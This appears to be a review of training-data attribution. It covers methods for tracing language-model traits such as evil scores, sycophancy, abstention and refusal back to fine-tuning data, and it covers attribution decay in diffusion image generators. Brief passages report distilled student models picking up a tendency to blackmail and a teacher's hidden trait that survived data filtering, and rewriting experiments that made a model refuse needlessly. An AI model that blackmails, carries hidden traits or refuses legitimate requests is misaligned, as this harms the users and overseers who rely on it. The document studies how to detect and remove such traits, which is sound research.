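For Qwen's evil score, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The shortcuts also did better than influence functions on opinions and medical advice, but on the mathematics problems the vector filter sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all. For sycophancy, the projection difference worked best on two datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what the model would have written anyway.

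These comparisons don't include deleting random examples or having a language model judge each example. A judge could be hard to beat on this data, where one of the bad medical answers tells a diabetic that skipping every third insulin dose might help the pancreas. In *GhostBusters*, a November 2026 post, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that simple methods such as language-model judges can work well when the behaviour is obvious from the documents.

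Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* criticises existing benchmarks for relying on deliberately poisoned datasets. Kowal and colleagues did run one test on ordinary data, using OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote to train chatbots. About 2–3% of the conversations were toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English conversations raised its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. It also raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3.

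The vector filter gave the best result. After fine-tuning on only the 5% of conversations that this filter ranked safest, the model still scored 67 on MTBench, and its evil score was 0.8. However, the evil score generally rose with the amount of training data, so a model trained on a random 5% might also have scored well below 2.3. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the filter's choice of conversations.

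*IF-Guide* (Zachary Coalson and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to make language models less toxic. Kowal and colleagues cite it as an earlier example of changing the behaviour that the scores measure.

### Rewriting the replies instead

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, cite recent studies in which deleting or upweighting training examples with high influence scores often had little more effect than doing the same to random examples. Either the scores had identified the wrong examples, or deletion and upweighting were the wrong treatments. To find out which, Luo and colleagues applied different treatments to the same examples.

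They traced abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. For four models with one to seven billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstaining replies to 300 such questions. They selected the 1,600 examples that most supported abstention, the 1,600 that most opposed it and several random sets of the same size. They then either deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight or rewrote them, and retrained each model with the data in the same order. Rewriting kept the prompt but replaced the reply with a stock refusal or a stock statement of compliance, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

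Deletion and upweighting had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Selecting more examples or changing the weights didn't fix this. Rewriting had much larger effects. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after the researchers rewrote the selected replies as refusals.

| Model | No rewriting | Random examples | Most supporting | Most opposing |
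|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

We expect rewriting examples to have more effect than deleting them, as with flipping a label, because rewriting removes the old reply and also adds a new one. Rewriting random examples is a fairer comparison, and selecting examples by influence score added 2 to 16 percentage points over that. Part of the gain came from models refusing too readily. In OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%.

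Rewriting can work even if the original replies had nothing to do with the model's behaviour. An unanswerable question is a good prompt for teaching abstention, whatever the original reply said. Luo and colleagues found that examples from both ends of the ranking tended to involve unanswerable questions. In OLMo2-1B, ranking by the size of the score, regardless of sign, also worked well. Ranking by score therefore seems to pick out relevant prompts, but this doesn't confirm that the scores correctly separated examples that had encouraged abstention from those that had discouraged it.

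Finding such prompts is not easy, though. Luo and colleagues also selected examples with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to detect signs that a question is unanswerable. Rewriting these examples as compliance had about as large an effect as using influence scores. Rewriting them as refusals had much less effect, probably because many of the original replies already abstained. Influence scores also gave larger and more lasting effects than TRAK, gradient similarity or choosing the examples with the highest loss. The comparison did not include a language-model judge.

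The rankings also carried over between models to some extent. When the researchers used OLMo2-1B's ranking to choose which examples to rewrite for the other three models, the effects were generally still much larger than with random selection. A developer could therefore compute the scores on a small model and apply them to a larger one, although the size of the effect varied.

### Toxicity and stereotypes

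Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusal of harmful requests as the target. They tested the retrained models on HarmBench (harmful requests), ToxiGen (toxic text about groups of people) and BBQ (questions that test for social stereotypes), among others. On all three, a higher score means a safer model.

| Treatment of 1,600 examples | HarmBench | ToxiGen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
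| None | 84.1% | 95.8% | 36.8% |
| Delete the most supporting | 82.5% | 92.9% | 35.9% |
| Delete random examples | 80.6% | 91.9% | 36.5% |
| Rewrite the most supporting as refusals | 85.9% | 92.7% | 36.5% |
| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 84.4% | 96.0% | 34.9% |
| Rewrite the most supporting as compliance | 41.6% | 78.7% | 35.7% |
| Rewrite random examples as compliance | 63.1% | 93.6% | 32.8% |

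Deleting the examples that most supported refusal did slightly less damage on HarmBench than deleting random ones, the opposite of what the influence scores predicted. Rewriting them as compliance lowered the ToxiGen score by 17 points, compared with two points for random examples. Rewriting the same examples as refusals also lowered the ToxiGen score, by three points, so it did not make the model less toxic. It also halved the model's score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, from 0.516 to 0.252.

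None of the treatments based on influence scores changed the BBQ result by more than about one point. This is little evidence of where the model's stereotypes came from, because the scores measured influence on refusal. The examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests may not be the ones that teach it to associate a job with one sex.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) also study refusal in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, but their work is closer to the subject. They fitted a linear formula that uses 75 features of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations to predict how likely the model is to begin a reply with "I can't". Features that respond to requests to portray protected groups as inferior had negative weights, so they predicted compliance. The researchers then estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the formula's weights.

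The formula predicts the model's refusals only roughly. On harmful prompts, its predictions were 67.3% accurate, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common answer. The formula's weights describe how the model responded to requests for stereotypes before the fine-tuning that the study traced, but they don't identify the texts from which the model learned the stereotypes or the habit of complying.

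A direct test would need a target that measures the bias itself. One could take pairs of questions that differ only in the group they mention, and use the average difference in the log-probability of an unfavourable answer as G(θ), the quantity whose gradient replaces that of the query's loss. The next step would be to remove or rewrite the highest-ranked examples, retrain the model, and measure the gap on questions about other topics, doing the same with random examples as a control. Good results on refusal, sycophancy or toxicity are not a substitute for this test.

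### Traits spread over many examples

Deleting training examples can also fail because no small set of them is responsible for the trait. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the replies of a teacher model. Rosser and colleagues describe work by Conmy in which students picked up negative emotion, a tendency to blackmail and political censorship from their teachers. Filtering out the documents that obviously showed a trait did not always stop the student from acquiring it.

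*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) discusses possible reasons why filtering supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data can leave a trait in place. One is that the model infers from the whole dataset what kind of assistant would write such replies. If any assistant that fits the remaining data would also have the trait, removing the most obvious examples changes little. Another is that the model learned about the assistant's character during pretraining, and some of the fine-tuning data, such as statements of the model's name, only indicates which character to adopt. The trait then need not appear anywhere in the fine-tuning data.

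A trait spread thinly across many examples is hard to find by ranking them, even if the scores contain information about it. Suppose 10,000 of 20,000 examples have a trait, and that this raises their average score by only a tenth of the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 2,000 will include about 1,090 examples with the trait, hardly more than the 1,000 expected by chance. Deleting the top 2,000 would leave almost nine-tenths of the examples with the trait in place. But if we already knew which examples had the trait, we could easily tell that the two groups differ, because the difference between their average scores would be seven times its standard error.

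Rosser and colleagues study two such groups from an earlier project, Phantom Transfer, which has replies from a clean teacher and from one with a hidden trait. Their method, GradDiff, is unsupervised, so the investigator doesn't have to name the trait in advance. They report that it can identify the trait. This diagnoses the dataset as a whole, so a developer can decide not to use a teacher's replies without knowing which ones are responsible for the trait.

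## Whether one training image can be responsible for a generated image

Deleting one training example won't remove a trait that depends on thousands of them. Similarly, in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT found that the more images an image generator trains on, the less any one of them affects a given picture. They call this attribution decay.

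Researchers have studied this question in diffusion models, the most common type of image generator. During training, a program adds random noise to the training images, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until an image appears. If all the random numbers stay the same, a model always produces the same picture. Researchers can therefore give two models the same random numbers and compare the pictures they produce.

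### Switching off the networks that saw an image

Dai and Gifford avoided retraining a generator for every image by building ensembles of networks, each trained on a different subset of the data, and averaging their predictions. To find out what an ensemble would have produced without a particular training image, they switched off every network trained on that image and generated again from the same noise.

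Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, explain how to divide the training data among several networks so that switching off every network trained on one source, such as an image or an artist, removes only that source. They assign each source to a different set of networks, with all sets the same size. With four networks and two per source, there are six possible sets, enough for six artists. If one artist's work went to networks 1 and 2, switching those off leaves networks 3 and 4, and every other artist's work was used to train at least one of them. With 22 networks and 11 per source, there are 705,432 possible sets.

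The method is exact in the sense that the remaining networks never saw the source. But Murata, Takida and colleagues point out in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) that it leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining without the source would. In the 22-network design, removing a source removes half the networks. If the picture still hardly changes, the source probably mattered little, but a large change may come from losing the networks rather than the source. Some of the decay could therefore come from the networks becoming more alike as they see more data. To rule this out, Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets, and found the decay there too.

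### How much the pictures changed

MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The researchers compared each generated picture with the versions made without each source, and recorded the largest difference, called the counterfactual radius. This radius shrank as an inverse power of the dataset's size, so each tenfold increase in data divided it by roughly the same factor. The result held for differences in pixels and in meaning, for models with text prompts, and when they kept the removed fraction of the data constant.

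When there was enough data, removing all of an artist's images, or all the photographs of one person, often had little effect. However, each artist or person contributed few images. In the 2024 preprint, the dataset with 744 artists had 1,336 images, fewer than two per artist. The largest art dataset had about 24 images per artist, and the largest set of celebrity photographs had about 20 per person. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of removing an artist whose work makes up several per cent of the data.

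"Little effect" also differs from no effect. Gordon (2026) writes in a picture caption that the output "won't change appreciably". In the preprint, only 14 of 3,731 pictures stayed exactly the same whichever source was missing, even in a model of pure black-and-white digits, where rounding can hide small changes. The preprint extrapolates that the changes would be imperceptible with 100 million training images, but its largest dataset has only about one six-hundredth as many.

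The researchers also compared the ensembles with 24 conventional diffusion models trained on the same data. The ensembles and the conventional models produced about equally good images by standard measures, although the ensembles did poorly with little data and better with more. This shows that the ensembles are reasonable image generators, but it doesn't test whether the conventional models show the same decay.

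### Does the result apply to ordinary models?

Work on ordinary diffusion models suggests that a generated image need not depend on any one training image. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of models on sets of faces with no images in common. With up to 100 images each, the models reproduced their training images. With 100,000 each, the two models produced nearly identical faces from the same noise, and these faces did not resemble images in either training set. No particular training image was necessary for such a face, since one of the two models was trained without it.

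In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) removed random halves of the training data. When the dataset was large enough, the probability of generating a given picture was nearly the same whichever half they removed.

Training time and noise level, as well as the amount of data, affect how much a model's output depends on its particular training images. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces produced nearly identical pictures at first, but began to copy their training images as training continued. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) found that models with separate training sets produced similar results when they started from high noise, but different results when they started from almost clean images.

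These tests used random subsets of fairly uniform collections. A commercial generator may be trained on billions of images but only a few of some obscure cartoon character, so the relevant dataset for a prompt naming that character is still small. For example, Murata and colleagues added a separate set of trained parameters for each of nine sources to a fixed base model, so they could remove a source exactly by leaving out its parameters. When they removed the source for an invented character, prompts with the character's name never produced the character.

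Nobody has yet shown whether the decay also occurs in large language models.

### The argument from removal to responsibility

Dai and Gifford's argument about responsibility has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If removing an item from the training data would leave a picture unchanged, the item is not responsible for the picture.
2. For many pictures from models with large training sets, removing any single item changes nothing, or almost nothing.
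3. So no single item is responsible for those pictures.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false when an outcome has two sufficient causes, a case philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose two people each start a fire, and either fire alone would have destroyed a house. Removing one fire would not have saved the house, so by this test neither person is responsible.

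It also happens in image generators. Murata and colleagues gave two of their characters a second source with nearly the same images, then removed the sources separately and together. They also measured how much worse the model became at predicting the noise in the original picture.

| Sources removed | Pictures showing the character | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0 |
| One twin | 73% or 76%, depending on the twin | 0.0047 or 0.0046 |
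| Both twins | 0% | 0.013 |

The pictures showed no effect of either twin alone, although the character depended entirely on the pair. Each twin did affect the loss, so whether removal "changes nothing" can depend on the measure. The two separate effects on the loss add up to only 0.0093, well below the joint effect. Adding up the scores of single images can underestimate the effect of a group here, as it can in classifiers.

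The Shapley value, from game theory, handles this case better. It averages the difference a source makes over all possible orders of adding the sources. If adding either twin first produces the character and adding the other changes nothing, each twin gets half the credit. In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024), Lin, Lu and colleagues use it to divide credit among contributors. An exact calculation needs a model for every combination of contributors, which means over a million models for 20 contributors. They instead sample combinations and fine-tune a smaller version of the model on each.

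Kadkhodaie and colleagues cite reports that diffusion models can reproduce their training images, which raises a related problem. If a dataset contains one copy of a photograph and the model reproduces it, removing that copy should change the output, so the test correctly identifies the source. This would be an exception to the general decay. But if the dataset contains 50 copies from different websites, removing any one leaves 49, so the test would rule out every copy even though the output reproduces the photograph. An investigator would have to find all the copies and treat them as one source.

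Removing an artist's files also doesn't remove the artist's influence on other people. *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) discusses whether a generator could imitate David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* without any of Hockney's work in its data. Dai calls such scenarios speculative but thinks a generator could, if the data contained traces of the painting. Those traces might be parodies, which wouldn't exist without the original. The experiment shows what a model would do without certain files, not what it would do if the artist had never worked.

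Even if we accept both premises, the conclusion covers only single items. Gifford goes further in MIT's announcement, describing outputs that aren't "attributable to anything on the internet". That doesn't follow, because training items can together determine an output that no single item determines, just as no single vote decides an election won by a thousand votes. In the preprint, removing a whole class of digits or clothing from the training data made the ensembles generate that class much less often, and retraining had a comparable effect. Dai and Gifford acknowledge there that they did not study removing several sources in combination, so their test can't distinguish a picture that depends on a few interchangeable images from one that depends slightly on thousands.

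### Influence scores for generated pictures

Influence functions also start from the effect of removing data, but they can score an image whose individual effect is tiny. For a diffusion model, the usual loss on an image x is

L(x, θ) = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²,

where ε is the added noise, x_t is the image at noise level t, ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise, and the average covers many noise levels and random draws. Mlodozeniec and colleagues put this loss into the ordinary influence formula, with the generated picture as the query. Ideally they would trace the probability of generating the picture, but that is hard to calculate, so the loss serves as a substitute.

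One study compared influence functions, with the curvature approximated by EK-FAC, against TRAK and a search for similar-looking images. For each generated picture, it removed the 2% or 10% of training images that each method ranked as most supportive, then retrained the model from scratch. On CIFAR-10 and a smaller version of it, removing the images chosen by influence functions consistently raised the loss on the generated picture more than removing those chosen by the other methods. Since 2% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is 1,000 images, this result is compatible with attribution decay. A well-chosen group of that size can matter even when no single image does.

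The scores were much worse at predicting the size of the effects. They often predicted that removing a group of training images would lower the loss on the picture, but removal mostly raised it. One likely reason is that the formula always identifies some images whose removal should lower the loss, whereas training on fewer images tends to make a model worse overall. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for exploring a model but needs more work before anyone relies on its numbers in a copyright dispute.

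The theory has also been an unreliable guide to which method works. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng et al.) found that replacing the loss in TRAK with theoretically unjustified alternatives gave much better results. Murata and colleagues tested this modified method, D-TRAK, against their exact removals. Its predictions for random combinations of the nine sources had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the true losses, compared with 0.40 to 0.47 for three measures of visual similarity. But nine distinct sources are a much easier case than thousands of overlapping ones.

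Several newer methods use unlearning to approximate retraining without some of the data. *GUDA* (2026) makes one unlearned model for each group of training images, then compares how well each one fits a generated picture with how well the original model does. This suits questions about groups, and the same unlearned models can be reused for every picture. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) also use unlearning in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, aiming to improve on current attribution methods, which they say are not reliable or robust enough for real-world use. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) still uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing single images, but measures the change in the model's denoising instead of the loss.

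### Looking for a pattern instead of a picture

Attribution decay makes it less likely that an auditor will find one image behind a biased output. Suppose a generator's training data has 10,000 pictures of surgeons, 9,000 of them showing men, and the generator draws men and women in the same proportions. Removing one picture of a man would lower the share of men by about 0.001 percentage points, a change that would take billions of generated pictures to detect. Removing 8,000 of the pictures of men would lower the share to 50%. Removing 8,000 pictures at random would leave it at about 90%, so the random halves in the earlier tests can't show where such a bias comes from.

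The auditor therefore needs to trace the gap across many generated pictures and group the training images by what they show. Adding up the influence scores for each kind of image, as Matlin and colleagues did with text, could help because it can reveal a difference that no single score would show. Since the scores predict the size of effects poorly, the auditor would still have to rebalance the suspected group, retrain the model, and compare the result with that of retraining after a random removal of the same size.

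Lin and colleagues come closest to this approach. They measured the demographic diversity of the faces that a model generated and divided the credit among the people who contributed its training data. They report that their method identified important contributors better than existing attribution methods did. An auditor still can't tell from a contributor's score which feature of that person's images affected the diversity measurement.
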